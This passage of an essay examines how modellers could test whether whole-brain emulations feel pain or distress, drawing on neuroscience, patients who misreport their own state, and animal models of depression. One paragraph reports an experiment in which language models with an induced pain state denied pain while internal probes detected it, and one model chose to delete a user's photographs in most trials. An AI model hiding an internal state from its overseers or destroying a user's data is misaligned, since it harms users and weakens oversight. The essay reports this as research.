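The data that a modeller holds back must also come from conditions other than those used for fitting. Sourmpis and colleagues tested this with artificial circuits whose wiring they knew. On ordinary trials held back from fitting, a standard network predicted slightly better than one with more biological constraints, with errors of 0.16 and 0.19. The team then stimulated or silenced one area and measured how much this changed the other area's chance of responding. The standard network's predictions of this change were wrong by 48.5 percentage points on average, and the constrained network's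 by 7. If the team had tested the networks only on ordinary trials, they would have picked the worse model. For distress, a modeller needs to hold back recordings of injured, frightened or sick animals, because more recordings of calm ones would not reveal this kind of error.

Holding back all such data would leave the affective circuits among the least constrained parts of the emulation, and so among the most likely to be wrong. A better plan is to split the data, fitting the emulation to neural recordings from some animals in pain and keeping data from other animals, and other kinds of marker, for the test.

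### Recording the inside and keeping the rejects

The last row of the table for the two-step circuit shows why internal recordings help. Once the error measure includes $h$, weakening $b$ no longer eliminates the error, so the optimiser has to repair the faulty connection. But such recordings are scarce. Zanichelli and colleagues cite an estimate that highly predictive models of the worm would require almost ten times as many as now exist. And if the recordings omit part of the affective circuits, the optimiser can match the recorded neurons and leave the fault in the unrecorded ones.

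Internal activity can reveal what behaviour does not, even when nobody has trained the system to suppress its expression. Ferrara (2026), in *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, artificially activated a pattern associated with pain in several language models. The models almost never reported pain when asked, but a simple classifier applied to their internal activity distinguished the pain pattern from one for sadness with at least 98 per cent accuracy. The pattern also affected their choices. When one model had to choose between deleting a user's photographs and turning on a lamp, it deleted the photographs in at least 80 per cent of trials under the pain pattern and at most 29 per cent under the sadness pattern. The classifier needed examples with known labels, which Ferrara had because the experiment created the states. For an emulation, the labels would have to come from living animals.

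Modellers can also log every run that they reject or adjust, which requires no new data. In the example above, the optimiser left all 1,000 parameter sets looking calm. With a log, the modeller would know which 250 had looked distressed beforehand. Of those, 140 (56 per cent) are still distressed, compared with 13 per cent of the other 750. The log should include each set's parameters before and after adjustment, so that the modeller can see where the optimiser made changes. If the changes are mostly in the connections leading into the affective circuits, the optimiser has probably relieved the distress. If they are mostly between those circuits and the muscles, the modeller should restore the old values there, keep the rest of the fit, and see whether the squealing comes back.

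## Whether cognitive and sensory fidelity extends to feeling

Recordings of animals in distress are scarce, so a modeller may try to infer how an emulation feels from how well it does other things. If an emulated rat sees, finds its way through a maze and remembers where the food was as the original did, the modeller might conclude that it probably feels as the original did too. Vision and memory are much easier to test than feeling, and testing them need not hurt anyone. How much someone can learn about pain, fear and mood from good results on these tests depends on whether faults in these abilities and faults in feeling tend to occur together.

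### Why competence might carry over

Thinking and feeling depend on some of the same neurons. Even in the worm, 11 neurons at the centre of the synaptic wiring help to control movement. *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans* (Ripoll-Sánchez, Watteyne and colleagues, 2023) reports that all 11 are also among the 25 neurons with the most connections through neuropeptides, signalling molecules that include the opioid peptides. An error in one of these neurons would probably disturb a simulated worm's crawling as well as its arousal, so a modeller might notice it.

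Emotion also guides ordinary decisions. A rat learns to avoid a place partly because being hurt there was unpleasant. An emulation that felt no unpleasantness should therefore make bad choices, some of which might show up in a test of learning.

The modeller also uses the same scan, the same neuron equations and the same rule for estimating synapse strengths throughout the brain, including the visual cortex and the amygdala. If these methods give the right results in the visual cortex, that is some reason to trust them in the amygdala.

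These are good reasons to be more confident after an emulation passes cognitive tests, but only up to a point. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an emulation has a 40 per cent chance of a general fault that would spoil both memory and feeling, such as a time step that is too long. It also has an independent 50 per cent chance of a fault that would spoil only feeling, such as a missing peptide. Before any tests, the probability that the emulation feels as the original did is 0.6 × 0.5, or 30 per cent. Passing every test of memory and navigation rules out the general fault and raises the probability to 50 per cent, but more tests of this kind would not raise it further. The inference from cognition to feeling is therefore strong only if few of the likely faults are specific to feeling.

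### Signals outside the wiring diagram

One reason to expect such faults is that the systems that regulate pain and mood rely heavily on chemicals that travel outside synapses, and a connectome does not record this signalling. Ripoll-Sánchez and colleagues worked out how much of the worm's signalling could travel this way. They combined laboratory tests of which peptides activate which receptors, data on which neurons make each peptide and receptor, and maps of where the neurons' fibres run. They counted one neuron as connected to another if the first makes a peptide, the second makes a receptor for it, and their fibres share a bundle.

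The resulting peptide network, built from 92 pairs of peptide and receptor genes, contains about 34 per cent of all possible connections between neurons, compared with 2.5 per cent for the synaptic network. Only about 5 per cent of the peptide connections join neurons that also share a synapse, so a modeller with a perfect map of the synapses would miss the other 95 per cent. Bentley, Branicky and colleagues (2016) had already reached a similar conclusion about monoamines, which include serotonin and dopamine, in *The Multilayer Connectome of Caenorhabditis elegans*.

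Some neurons would look almost irrelevant on a synaptic map. The two CAN neurons have no chemical synapses, yet they can exchange peptide signals with much of the nervous system, and a worm dies without them. Six other neurons have more peptide connections than any of the 11 neurons at the centre of the wiring. Researchers have linked three of the six to sleep and arousal, but know little about what the other three do.

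This is a map of signals that could occur. Nobody has shown that each of them does occur in a living worm, or how strong it is. Ripoll-Sánchez and colleagues call the map a draft, and they expect the real network to be denser because they chose cautious criteria and many receptors still have no known peptide. Whether a worm feels anything is doubtful, but mammals also use peptides widely. One approved drug relieves nausea after chemotherapy by blocking the receptor for a peptide called substance P, so at least one very unpleasant feeling depends on this kind of signal.

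Vision and memory depend on neuromodulators as well, so they differ from feeling only in degree. But a modeller can often test vision over a second or two, during which the levels of slow-acting chemicals hardly change. Low mood may last for months, and a model that holds those levels constant cannot reproduce whatever changes them.

Feeling also depends on signals from the body. Hunger, nausea and breathlessness begin largely in organs that an emulation lacks unless someone models them. To run a maze, an emulated rat needs eyes and legs but not a gut, so a body model built for navigation may leave out much of what makes a rat feel ill.

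Finally, neuroscientists have better recordings of the brain's surface than of its depths. Zanichelli and colleagues report that calcium imaging can now cover about a million neurons in the mouse cortex. In an experiment published in 2019, researchers imaging the amygdala, deep in the mouse brain, recorded an average of 117 neurons per session. The gap is partly due to the experiment's age, but modellers still have much less data for fitting and testing models of deep structures.

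### Sensing pain without minding it

These are reasons to think that feeling could go wrong even when cognition and sensation do not. Studies of people and animals show that this happens, at least for pain.

Rainville and colleagues (1997), in *Pain affect encoded in human anterior cingulate but not somatosensory cortex*, used hypnosis to change how unpleasant a pain was without changing how strong it felt. According to Miltner, Franz and Naumann (2024), in *Neuroscientific results of experimental studies on the control of acute pain*, eight people who responded strongly to hypnosis received painful heat while a scanner measured blood flow in their brains, and the experimenters suggested that the heat would feel more or less unpleasant. Their ratings of unpleasantness changed as suggested, while their ratings of intensity stayed about the same. Activity in the anterior cingulate cortex, a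 region on the inner surface of the frontal lobes, changed with the unpleasantness, but activity in the primary somatosensory cortex, which maps touch on the body, did not.

Hofbauer and colleagues tried the reverse in *Cortical representation of the sensory dimension of pain* (2001), giving ten people suggestions about the intensity of pain. This time activity in the primary somatosensory cortex changed. But the ratings of intensity and unpleasantness did not separate as neatly as the brain regions. In *Brain Imaging Studies of the Hypnotic Modulation of Pain Sensation* (1998), Rainville explains that when volunteers felt stronger or weaker pain, they also found it more or less unpleasant.

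Because of that asymmetry, an emulation that got the strength of a pain wrong would probably get its unpleasantness wrong too, but one that got the strength right could still get the unpleasantness wrong. The researchers tested small groups of people selected for responding to hypnosis, so the result may not hold in the same form for everyone. Still, hypnosis made people mind the same heat more or less by changing the state of their brains, without changing their connectomes.

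Corder, Ahanonu and colleagues (2019) report a more direct experiment in *An amygdalar neural ensemble that encodes the unpleasantness of pain*. They fixed miniature microscopes to the heads of nine mice and watched neurons in the basolateral amygdala while they applied heat, cold and pinpricks to a hind paw. About 24 per cent of the active neurons responded to painful stimuli. Most of these also responded to other things, such as a bitter taste or a puff of air, but about 6 per cent of all the neurons responded only to pain.

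The team then engineered other mice so that a drug could silence the neurons that had been active during pinpricks. With these neurons silenced, the mice still noticed painful stimuli and pulled their paws away as usual, but they paid much less attention to the paw afterwards and made fewer attempts to escape. On a track that was painfully cold at one end and painfully hot at the other, mice without the drug soon learned to avoid both ends, while mice with the drug went there more often and stayed longer. Silencing the neurons did not change the mice's behavior in a standard anxiety test, and the mice still learned to prefer sugar water.

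An emulated mouse with the same cells missing would flinch from a pin, explore normally and enjoy sugar. It would fail the track test, as the argument from decisions predicts, but only because the track hurts. A maze with food at the end would not expose the fault. The real mice could not say what they felt, so the claim that their pain became less unpleasant is inferred from their escape attempts and choices.

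Some people with brain damage can describe the same separation. In pain asymbolia, a patient recognises pain but seems not to mind it. Paul Schilder and Erwin Stengel described a case in 1928, and doctors have reported only about 30 since, according to *Deep Brain Stimulation of the Posterior Insula in Chronic Pain*. Schilder and Stengel's patient could tell sharp from blunt all over her body, but she barely reacted when they pricked, pinched or struck her, and she never tried to get away. *Pain suffering and the self* (2024) cites a later group of six patients who did not withdraw from painful stimuli and seemed unable to learn to protect themselves. Five also did not react to verbal threats.

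The neurologist Norman Geschwind suggested that damage near the insula, a fold of cortex beneath the side of the brain, cuts the link between the regions that sense pain and the amygdala. If he was right, a modeller could get one connection wrong and produce an emulated person with asymbolia, who would still describe a pinprick accurately.

### Feeling without the brakes

The opposite failure is also possible. *Preserved emotional awareness of pain in a patient with extensive bilateral damage* (Feinstein, Khalsa and colleagues, 2015) describes a man known as Roger, whose viral brain infection at 28 destroyed all of his amygdala, 99 per cent of his anterior cingulate cortex and 90 per cent of his insula. Many researchers had thought these regions were essential to the unpleasantness of pain. Roger's intelligence, speech and attention remained normal, but he had severe amnesia and had lost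 his senses of smell and taste.

The researchers put Roger's hand in circulating water at 0 °C four times and, for comparison, in warm water. He could not see the tank and did not know which temperature to expect. In warm water he reported no pain and kept his hand in for the full three minutes. In cold water he rated the pain 10 out of 10 in three trials and 8.7 in the fourth. He pulled his hand out after an average of 87 seconds, compared with 185 seconds for 29 healthy men, and he shouted louder and more often than they did.

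Feinstein and colleagues conclude that the destroyed regions are not necessary for suffering from pain and may do more to keep it under control. *Pain Perception and Modulation* (2025), a review of pain circuits, describes how the central part of the amygdala can raise or lower pain through its connections to the periaqueductal grey, and how it helps suppress pain when an animal has to escape from danger. An emulation that lacked these connections might feel more pain than the original would.

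Facial expression, one of the usual markers, would not have revealed the difference. An expert scored Roger's expressions without knowing which water his hand was in. When they showed pain, they scored an average of 2.52 out of 16, within the normal range for healthy men in a similar test. His words and early withdrawal set him apart. Faulty copying might also leave an emulated person unable to say what they felt.

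Roger is one patient, and most of the comparison group were much younger than he was. His case is also hard to reconcile with the results in mice, which seemed to mind pain less when cells in the amygdala were silenced. Timing may explain the difference. Corder's team silenced the cells briefly, whereas Roger's brain had decades to reorganise, and Feinstein and colleagues think it probably did. An emulation that cannot rewire itself could not recover this way, so a missing amygdala might affect it more the way the drug affected the mice.

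An emulation could also err in the other direction and feel too much pain, even with no tissue missing. Corder and colleagues also injured a nerve in some mice and found that the response of the pain-sensitive amygdala cells to a light touch grew by 291 per cent, while in uninjured mice it fell by 38 per cent. The injured mice then tried to escape from touches that had not bothered them before the injury. An emulator who set the input to these cells too high might likewise create a mouse that sees and remembers perfectly but finds its bedding painful.

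### What the big cortex models have shown

The largest brain simulations of the past year do not test whether competence extends to feeling. In November 2025, a Japanese and American team simulated a whole mouse cortex on the Fugaku supercomputer. The simulation had almost ten million neurons and 26 billion synapses in 86 regions, according to the University of Electro-Communications' *One of World's Most Detailed Virtual Brain Simulations* (2025). Each neuron had hundreds of compartments, and the simulation ran 32 times slower than real time, according to GeekWire (2025).

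The achievement was running such a detailed model at this scale. The Allen Institute's *One of World's Most Detailed Virtual Brain Simulations* illustrates the model with the cortex at rest. Anton Arkhipov, one of the project's leaders, told GeekWire that the model lacked plasticity, neuromodulators and detailed sensory input, and stressed that the ability to run a simulation does not make it biologically realistic. The university's announcement suggests using the model to study epilepsy, Alzheimer's disease and attention, but mentions no measure of pain, fear or mood.

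The cortex holds only about 10 million of the mouse's 70 million neurons. A cortex-only model leaves out the hypothalamus, which controls many hormones, and the brainstem, which contains the periaqueductal grey. It could include the anterior cingulate cortex, whose activity followed unpleasantness in the hypnosis experiment, but that region would lack much of its normal input.

*CerebroSim* (September 2026) describes a simulation at the scale of the human brain, with about 100 trillion synapses. The simulation uses simple leaky integrate-and-fire neurons, long-range connections based on brain scans, and random input in place of background activity. The developers left out plasticity because they judged the biological evidence too thin to set its parameters. Their main results concern computing. For instance, they achieved 94 per cent of the ideal gain in speed when they spread the same model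 over more processors. They also show plots of when the neurons fired.

Other modellers have made closer comparisons with biology. Zanichelli and colleagues describe how the Blue Brain Project tested its detailed cortex model on whisker and visual-like stimuli and on the effects of inactivating cells. These are useful tests of sensation, and some check responses to intervention, but they give no evidence about whether a stimulus is unpleasant.

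Mood is particularly difficult to test because detailed simulations run so slowly. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (August 2026), a review, notes that simulating ten minutes of activity in a detailed model of one region of rat cortex takes about six days on a large cluster. The mouse cortex model runs much faster, but simulating two weeks, the usual minimum for diagnosing depression in people, would still take about 15 months. Smaller models run faster but have similar gaps, as Eon Systems acknowledges about its fly model.

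### One claim for each system

None of these teams claimed that its model felt anything. A modeller who wants to claim that an emulated mouse feels something should do so separately for each system involved, with a test that the system could fail.

| What the modeller claims | A test that bears on it | Evidence that it can go wrong separately |
|---|---|---|
| It detects harmful stimuli | It pulls its paw away at the same pressure as a living mouse | Silencing amygdala cells left withdrawal intact but reduced escape |
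| It finds them as unpleasant as a mouse would | It avoids the hot and cold ends of a track to the same degree | The same mice, and people with pain asymbolia |
| It keeps pain within normal limits | Its pain eases when it has to flee from danger | Roger's extreme reaction to cold water |
| It is as anxious as a mouse would be | It spends as long on the exposed arms of a raised maze | Mice that minded pain less were as anxious as before |

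The third row is the easiest to forget, because a strong reaction to pain may reassure a modeller who worries mainly that the emulation feels nothing. A strong reaction could equally mean that nothing is restraining the emulated mouse's pain. The test therefore has to compare how strongly and for how long the emulation reacts with the range in living mice. The four rows do not test for low mood, nausea, loneliness or any other feeling that has its own chemistry.

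## Reports from impaired human emulations

Sandberg suggested that testers could ask an emulated person how they feel, which they can't do with an emulated mouse. The person could say where it hurts and when the pain began, and could answer questions that nobody thought of while building the emulation.

A human emulation can be asked how it feels, but the answer comes from the emulated brain. The person has to be in some state, notice it and put it into words, and a copying error could damage any of these steps. The worst error would both cause distress and impair the person's ability to notice or report it.

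Suppose, using invented numbers, that an emulated person has a 30 per cent chance of being in distress, and that anyone not in distress would say "I feel fine" when asked. If a reporting fault makes 10 per cent of distressed emulations say the same, hearing this answer lowers the probability of distress to 4 per cent. If the fault affects 50 per cent of them, the probability falls only to 18 per cent. The usefulness of asking therefore depends on how often damage that causes distress also impairs reporting. Neurologists have long seen patients who are wrong about their own condition, and these patients give some idea of how an emulation's reports could fail.

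### Patients who are wrong about themselves

Some people paralysed on one side of the body by a stroke insist that they can still move that side. This is a form of anosognosia, a lack of awareness of one's own impairment. Vocat, Staub and colleagues (2010), in *Anosognosia for hemiplegia*, followed 58 people whose strokes had damaged the right side of the brain and weakened the left arm. They found anosognosia in 32 per cent of patients at three days, 18 per cent at one week and 5 per cent at six months. Gainotti (2023), in *Is Anosognosia for Left-Sided Hemiplegia Due to a Specific Self-Awareness Defect*, cites frequencies from under 20 to over 50 per cent, and attributes the spread partly to differences in how long after the stroke researchers tested people and what they counted as unawareness.

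Some paralysed patients with anosognosia, a lack of awareness of their own deficit, claim to have clapped when a doctor asks them to. Vocat and colleagues found that patients' mood and optimism did not predict anosognosia, which makes wishful thinking an unlikely general explanation. Loss of the sense of where one's limbs are did predict it in the first days, as did damage to the insula. One blocked artery can therefore cause both paralysis and unawareness of it, and an error in scanning one block of tissue might do the same in an emulation.

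People with Anton's syndrome, which is much rarer, are blind because of brain damage but believe that they can see. *Anton's syndrome due to cerebrovascular disease* (Maddula, Lutton and Keegan, 2009) describes an 83-year-old woman who walked into objects and confidently misdescribed her doctor's tie. She later asked a nurse to light some candles because the room seemed dark. *Beliefs in Right Hemisphere Syndromes* (Langer and Bogousslavsky, 2025) reports that the Roman philosopher Seneca wrote about a blind woman who kept asking to go out because the house was dark. Patients with Anton's syndrome lose their sight, lack access to that loss, and give false explanations, yet both women had noticed that something was wrong.

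Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder that usually follows years of heavy drinking and poor nutrition, affects reports about the past. Patients confabulate, meaning they make false statements without intending to deceive. *A neurophenomenological model for the role of the hippocampus in temporal consciousness* treats confabulation as a defining sign of the syndrome, although it also occurs in other conditions. A patient who has been in hospital for weeks might say that he spent yesterday at work. *Confabulations in Cases of Dementia* describes a theory that such statements are often real memories assigned to the wrong time. The patient cannot access his past states and gives an explanation in place of the missing memory. An emulated person with this fault might describe a present headache correctly but be quite wrong about how last week went.

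Surgeons have sometimes treated severe epilepsy by cutting the fibres that join the two halves of the brain. In an experiment on one of these split-brain patients, Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed a chicken's claw to the left half, which controls speech, and a snowy scene to the right half. The patient's left hand, which the right half controls, chose a picture of a shovel. Asked why, he said that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. His left half had no access to the real reason, so he invented one. Gazzaniga also described a woman whose right half saw a frightening film. She correctly reported that she felt scared, but she mistook the cause and wondered whether she was afraid of him. The operation is rare, so this evidence comes from a handful of people.

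Healthy people also give false explanations. In the first experiment on choice blindness, volunteers chose the more attractive of two faces and then explained their choice. In 3 of 15 trials, the experimenter secretly swapped the pictures before the explanation. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* reports that volunteers missed 87 per cent of the swaps when they happened, and that some justified their choice with features that only the rejected face had. *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness* reports that these explanations did not differ measurably from genuine ones in qualities such as certainty and detail.

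However, the underlying preference often survives. Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach (2014), in *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, had 88 people rate faces, then showed them some altered ratings as their own. The volunteers missed about 41 per cent of the alterations. When told that some ratings had been changed and asked for the originals, they gave the altered rating in only 3 per cent of trials. But Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014), in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, note that people may come to like an option more after accepting it as their own choice.

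| Precedent | What fails | What a similar fault might do in an emulated person |
|---|---|---|
| Anosognosia for paralysis | Movement, and access to its loss | Denies a fault that testers can plainly see |
| Anton's syndrome | Sight, access to its loss, and the explanation | Blames the virtual room for a fault in the visual cortex |
| Korsakoff's syndrome | Memory of past states, and the explanation | Says that a distressing week was pleasant |
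| Split brain | One half's access to the other, and the explanation | Reports fear correctly but blames the tester |
| Choice blindness | Mainly the explanation | Defends an answer that they never gave |

Nearly all these mistakes are about abilities, memories or reasons rather than how the person feels now. They are good evidence that an emulated person could be wrong about whether their brain is damaged, or about why they feel bad. They are much weaker evidence that someone could be in agony and sincerely deny it. But doctors would find such an error hard to notice, because they can see that an arm is paralysed but have no comparable way to see a pain that the patient has missed.

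Patients who deny their paralysis are not necessarily content. Langer and Bogousslavsky cite a study that found depression equally common in stroke patients with and without anosognosia. An emulated person's cheerful remarks about their paralyzed arm would therefore be weak evidence about their mood, so testers would have to ask about it separately.

### When bystanders are wrong

Knowing about these patients may lead testers to ignore what an impaired person says and rely on their own judgement, which research on dementia shows is risky. *Inter-rater agreement of the Quality of Life-Alzheimer's Disease (QoL-AD)* compares how 1,330 people with dementia rated their quality of life with how their carers rated it. The patients' average was 33.2 and the carers' was 29.8, on a scale from 13 to 52, and the two sets of ratings agreed poorly. *Quality of Life Assessments in Individuals With Young-Onset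 Dementia and Their Caregivers* reports a wider gap in younger people with dementia, at 35.7 against 29.0.

The patients may be overlooking their problems, or the carers may be overlooking what the patients still enjoy. *Understanding the influence of different proxy perspectives* cites evidence that people with mild to moderate dementia can rate their quality of life reliably. Agreement between outsiders doesn't show that their ratings are right. Robertson, Cooper and colleagues (2017), in *Proxy rated quality of life of care home residents with dementia*, found no overall difference between relatives' and care staff's ratings of residents. But both groups' ratings were related to the residents' physical and mental health, so both may have judged from the same visible problems and made the same mistake. Buchholz, Engel and colleagues (2025), in *Health‐related Quality of Life in People living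 with Dementia*, report both over- and underestimation by carers among 174 pairs of patients and carers.

Bystanders seem to do even worse with locked-in syndrome, in which a person is conscious but almost completely paralysed and often communicates by moving their eyes. *A European survey on attitudes towards pain and end of life issues* reports that 56 per cent of 3,332 conference attendees would not want to be kept alive in that condition. In *A survey on self-assessed well-being in a cohort of chronic locked-in syndrome*, Bruno, Bernheim and colleagues (2011) asked people living with it to rate their well-being from +5, for the best period of their life before the syndrome, to −5, for the worst period ever. Of the 65 whose answers the researchers analysed, 47 (72 per cent) gave a rating of 0 or above, with a median of +3. The other 18 had a median of −4.

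These figures probably overstate how happy locked-in people are. The researchers invited 168 members of a patients' association, and 77 did not reply. Another 26 left out some of the ratings, and they had more pain than those who completed them. Helpers relayed the answers, which may have discouraged complaints. Only half of the happy respondents wanted doctors to resuscitate them if their heart stopped. But even if everyone missing from the analysis was unhappy, the 47 happy respondents would still make up 28 per cent of those invited. Unless their reports were false, a bystander who assumed that all locked-in people are miserable would be wrong about them.

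An emulated person with a crude body and dull senses might seem to testers to be in a dreadful condition. If that person said they were content, testers should not dismiss the answer merely because they themselves would hate to live that way. They should be even slower to dismiss a complaint. Patients with anosognosia or Anton's syndrome deny problems they have, but do not usually invent problems they lack. These disorders therefore give testers a reason to doubt an emulation that reports feeling fine, but hardly any reason to doubt one that reports feeling terrible.

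### How doctors uncover a false report

Unawareness in anosognosia is often limited to particular deficits, which makes reports more useful than the first cases suggest. *Multiple Dissociations in Patients With Disorders of Body Awareness* (Bottini, Magnani and colleagues, 2018) describes patients who are unaware of weakness in only one limb, or who know they have lost feeling on one side but not that they have lost movement. Langer and Bogousslavsky mention patients who denied paralysis but acknowledged back pain, fatigue or a hernia. An emulated person who is wrong about their arm may therefore be right about their headache. But accurate reports about vision would not guarantee accurate reports about mood.

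Unawareness can also lift temporarily. Running water into a patient's ear canal stimulates the balance organs, and some patients then recognise their paralysis. *Remission of anosognosia for right hemiplegia and neglect after caloric vestibular stimulation* describes one patient whose awareness improved dramatically while other deficits, such as impaired language, did not change. Kim, Park and Kim (2025), in *Systematic Review of the Treatment of Anosognosia for Hemiplegia in Stroke*, found that the benefit is immediate but brief. One patient regained awareness instantly and permanently after watching a video of themselves, though another patient relapsed. Most of the nine studies they reviewed describe only one or a few patients.

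Testers could play an emulated person a recording in which they wince while saying that nothing hurts. But choice blindness shows that people will defend false information about themselves, so the recording might persuade someone that they had been in pain when they had not. Testers could instead temporarily change the parameters of the self-monitoring circuits, which would give the person no hint about the expected answer. If the person then reported a pain they had just denied, the denial would look doubtful. But the change might have caused the pain, so testers would need to check that activity in the affective circuits had stayed the same.

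Indirect tests can reveal knowledge that a patient denies having. In *Implicit awareness in anosognosia for hemiplegia*, Fotopoulou, Pernigo and colleagues (2010) asked 14 stroke patients to finish sentences with an unrelated word, which meant holding back the obvious one. All 14 were paralysed on one side, and seven of them denied it. Compared with the patients who knew that they were paralysed, those seven were slowed more by sentences about paralysis than by other unpleasant sentences. Yet they rated the sentences about paralysis as irrelevant to themselves. The pattern was clear in six of the seven, and the test detected knowledge of a disability, not a feeling. A similar test could still compare an emulated person's reactions to sentences about pain with their denial of pain.

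### What makes a report better evidence

A person's report is evidence about a feeling only if they would have answered differently had they felt differently. Asking an emulated person therefore avoids the circularity only if evidence other than their own reports shows that their answers depend on their feelings.

An emulation fitted to the original's past speech may fail this test completely. Suppose the original always said "can't complain", even after a bereavement. Fitting the emulation to recordings of that person's conversation will reward it for saying the same, just as fitting to calm behaviour can train away a squeal. If the emulated person would say "can't complain" whether or not they were in distress, the answer does not change the 30 per cent probability of distress. A good imitation of the original's voice and phrasing makes the answer more convincing to friends and relatives,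 but it does not make the answer better evidence.

Testers can check an emulation's report that it is fine against a measure that bypasses speech. In the example in which half of distressed emulations wrongly say they are fine, that report left an 18 per cent probability of distress. Suppose testers also offer the person a chance to end the session early by giving up something they enjoy. Of the distressed people who say they are fine, 70 per cent would leave, compared with 10 per cent of people who are not in distress. If the person stays, the probability of distress falls to 7 per cent. If they leave, it rises to 60 per cent, and the testers should stop relying on the report. The choice helps only if it does not depend on the same damaged circuits as speech, and it does not help someone whose blocked output prevents them from acting on it.

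The anosognosia test that Vocat and colleagues used begins with a general question, then asks about the affected limb, then has the patient try to move it. Some patients admit the problem only at the second or third stage. To check whether an emulated person's report is stable, testers should likewise follow "How are you?" with specific questions, reverse the wording so that "yes" does not always mean "fine", and never remind the person of an earlier answer. Rephrasing can expose a stock reply or a wish to please, but it will not expose a settled false belief, since many patients with anosognosia keep denying the problem however often doctors challenge them.

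Testers can also repeat the questions with slightly different parameters, all consistent with the measurements. If the emulated person says "fine" with half of the parameter sets and "terrible" with the rest, the answer depends on a modeller's guess. If every set gives the same answer, that guess is less likely to explain it, but a fault common to all the sets would produce the same agreement. Each extra run may be distressing, so testers should keep the sessions short.

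Before the scan, the original person could rate ordinary experiences, such as a stuffy room, a sad film and a favourite piece of music, and predict what they would say and choose in each. Someone outside the team would withhold these records from the modellers until the emulated person had gone through the same experiences. If the emulated person rated the sad film and the music alike, that would reveal a fault without much suffering. The original could also warn the testers about personal habits, for instance that they claim to be fine when they are not, but always stop listening to music at those times.

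The original person's predictions about unfamiliar conditions deserve less weight. Many people who imagine being locked in think they would rather die, but most of the locked-in patients who answered Bruno and colleagues' survey said they were happy. An emulated person who enjoys a life that the original expected to hate may therefore be adapting normally. Responses to ordinary experiences, such as stuffy rooms and sad films, are a better basis for comparison, but they cover only mild feelings. Severe pain and despair may depend on circuits that those experiences hardly use, or may impair the person's ability to report them.

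## What animal models of pain and depression show about validity

Rats and mice can't rate their own pain or mood, so researchers who use them to study human pain and depression have to infer from behaviour that an animal's state resembles a patient's. Psychiatrists and drug companies have argued about such inferences for more than half a century. A modeller who takes an emulated rat's squeal as a sign of distress makes the same kind of inference, but from a copy of an animal rather than from another species.

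### Three kinds of validity

In *The validity of animal models of depression*, Willner (1984) assessed 18 procedures meant to produce something like depression in animals, or at least to identify drugs that treat it. Willner used three tests that researchers still apply.

| Test | In short | What Willner required of a model of depression |
|---|---|---|
| Face validity | It looks alike | It resembles depression in several ways. These are specific to depression and occur together in some group of patients. It has no features that patients lack. Antidepressants work only, or work better, after repeated doses. |
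| Construct validity | The same thing lies underneath | The animal's behaviour and the matching feature of depression each have one clear interpretation. The two are homologous, meaning that they correspond in origin as well as appearance. Both evidence and theory link that feature to depression. |
| Predictive validity | It responds to treatment in the same way | It picks out effective treatments of several chemical kinds, misses none and includes no ineffective ones. Drugs that are more potent in patients are more potent in the model. |

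Many researchers now define construct validity more simply. The review *Neural signaling mechanisms in depression* describes it as a match between the causes and biology of the model and those of the human illness. Willner had refused to require such a match, because nobody knew what caused depression and researchers wanted animal models partly to find out. A modeller who wants to learn whether an emulation's affective circuits work like a rat's has much the same problem, and can't start by requiring that they do.

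### Floating rats

Researchers have argued about face validity most fiercely over the forced swim test. A researcher puts a rat or mouse in a cylinder of water, usually for five or six minutes. The animal can't climb out or stand on the bottom. It swims and tries to escape, then floats, moving only enough to keep its nose above the surface. The researcher measures how soon it starts floating and how long it floats. Many antidepressants delay or shorten this phase.

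*Validity arguments on the legitimacy and ethics of the forced swim* (Han, 2026) traces the forced swim test to Roger Porsolt, who worked for drug companies and introduced it in 1977 as a quick way to screen antidepressants. Porsolt had noticed rats going still in a water maze and felt intuitively that they "had simply given up hope". The name "behavioural despair" made a screening tool look like a model of depression. In the early 2000s, researchers began using the test to decide whether genetically altered mice were depressed.

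Other researchers thought the animals were coping. *Rodent tests of depression and anxiety* describes an experiment that left rats in the water for up to two hours. Those that floated stayed up, while those that struggled more eventually sank. Their behaviour in the first 15 minutes predicted which would sink. Rats also floated more if they had already spent time in the cylinder, even when it was empty, which suggests that they learn to float. Han cites another group who found signs that rats were less stressed in sessions where they floated more.

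The sinking experiment shows that floating has a sensible explanation that doesn't require despair, since rats may float to save energy. It doesn't prove that floating rats are content, because a rat could save energy and still feel miserable. Yet 72 per cent of papers from 2014 to 2018 interpreted floating as depression-like, according to a survey Han cites. The share was 58 per cent for 2018 to 2020, when only 14 per cent mentioned coping or another interpretation.

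Willner credited the test with "some small degree" of face validity, because depressed people also do worst at tasks that need sustained effort. The *Position paper* (2024) from the NC3Rs, Britain's national centre for reducing animal use in research, now gives it no face validity and calls its use as a model of depression "indefensible", though it accepts that the test detects many existing antidepressants.

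British regulators had drawn the same distinction a few months earlier. In *Animal Experiments*, the Home Office minister Hanson (2025) told Parliament that his department had granted no licences for the test as a model of depression since March 2024. The department may still license the test for screening antidepressants and for studying the biology of stress, where no non-animal method exists. Three licences remained, all due to expire by 2028. The UK government's *Replacing animals in science* strategy, published in November 2025, went further, saying that the regulator should assume by default that the test's benefits don't justify its harms. The government aims to replace the remaining uses by the end of the current parliament. Han reports that New Zealand's regulator declined to ban the test and that American and European drug regulators have not formally restricted it.

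An emulation can easily acquire face validity. A modeller could film living rats in the forced swim test and adjust an emulated rat until it stopped swimming after the same number of seconds. The resemblance would show that the adjustment had worked. The emulated rat might float because its motor commands fade, because a trained controller has learned to float, or because it is in the same state as the living rat. Even in the last case, nobody could say whether it had despaired, because it is still unsettled whether the living rat does.

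### A better marker

The mouse grimace scale has fared better than the forced swim test. For *Coding of facial expressions of pain in the laboratory mouse* (2010), Langford and colleagues injected mice in the belly with dilute acetic acid, which causes cramps, and filmed their faces before and afterwards. Scorers who did not know when each picture was taken rated five features from 0 to 2: narrowed eyes, a bulging nose, bulging cheeks, and the positions of the ears and whiskers. The first three also occur in people in pain. When the scorers judged only whether a mouse was in pain, they were right about 72 per cent of the time with ordinary video and 97 per cent with high-definition video.

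The evidence for the scale goes beyond its resemblance to a human grimace. Morphine lowered the scores, and larger doses lowered them more. Damage to the front of the insula reduced the grimacing but not the writhing, so the grimace seems to be more than a reflex to the injury. Mice with this damage may have minded the cramps less, or they may only have lost the ability to show their pain. Roger, the man who had lost most of his insula, had an ordinary pained expression while he rated his pain 10 out of 10.

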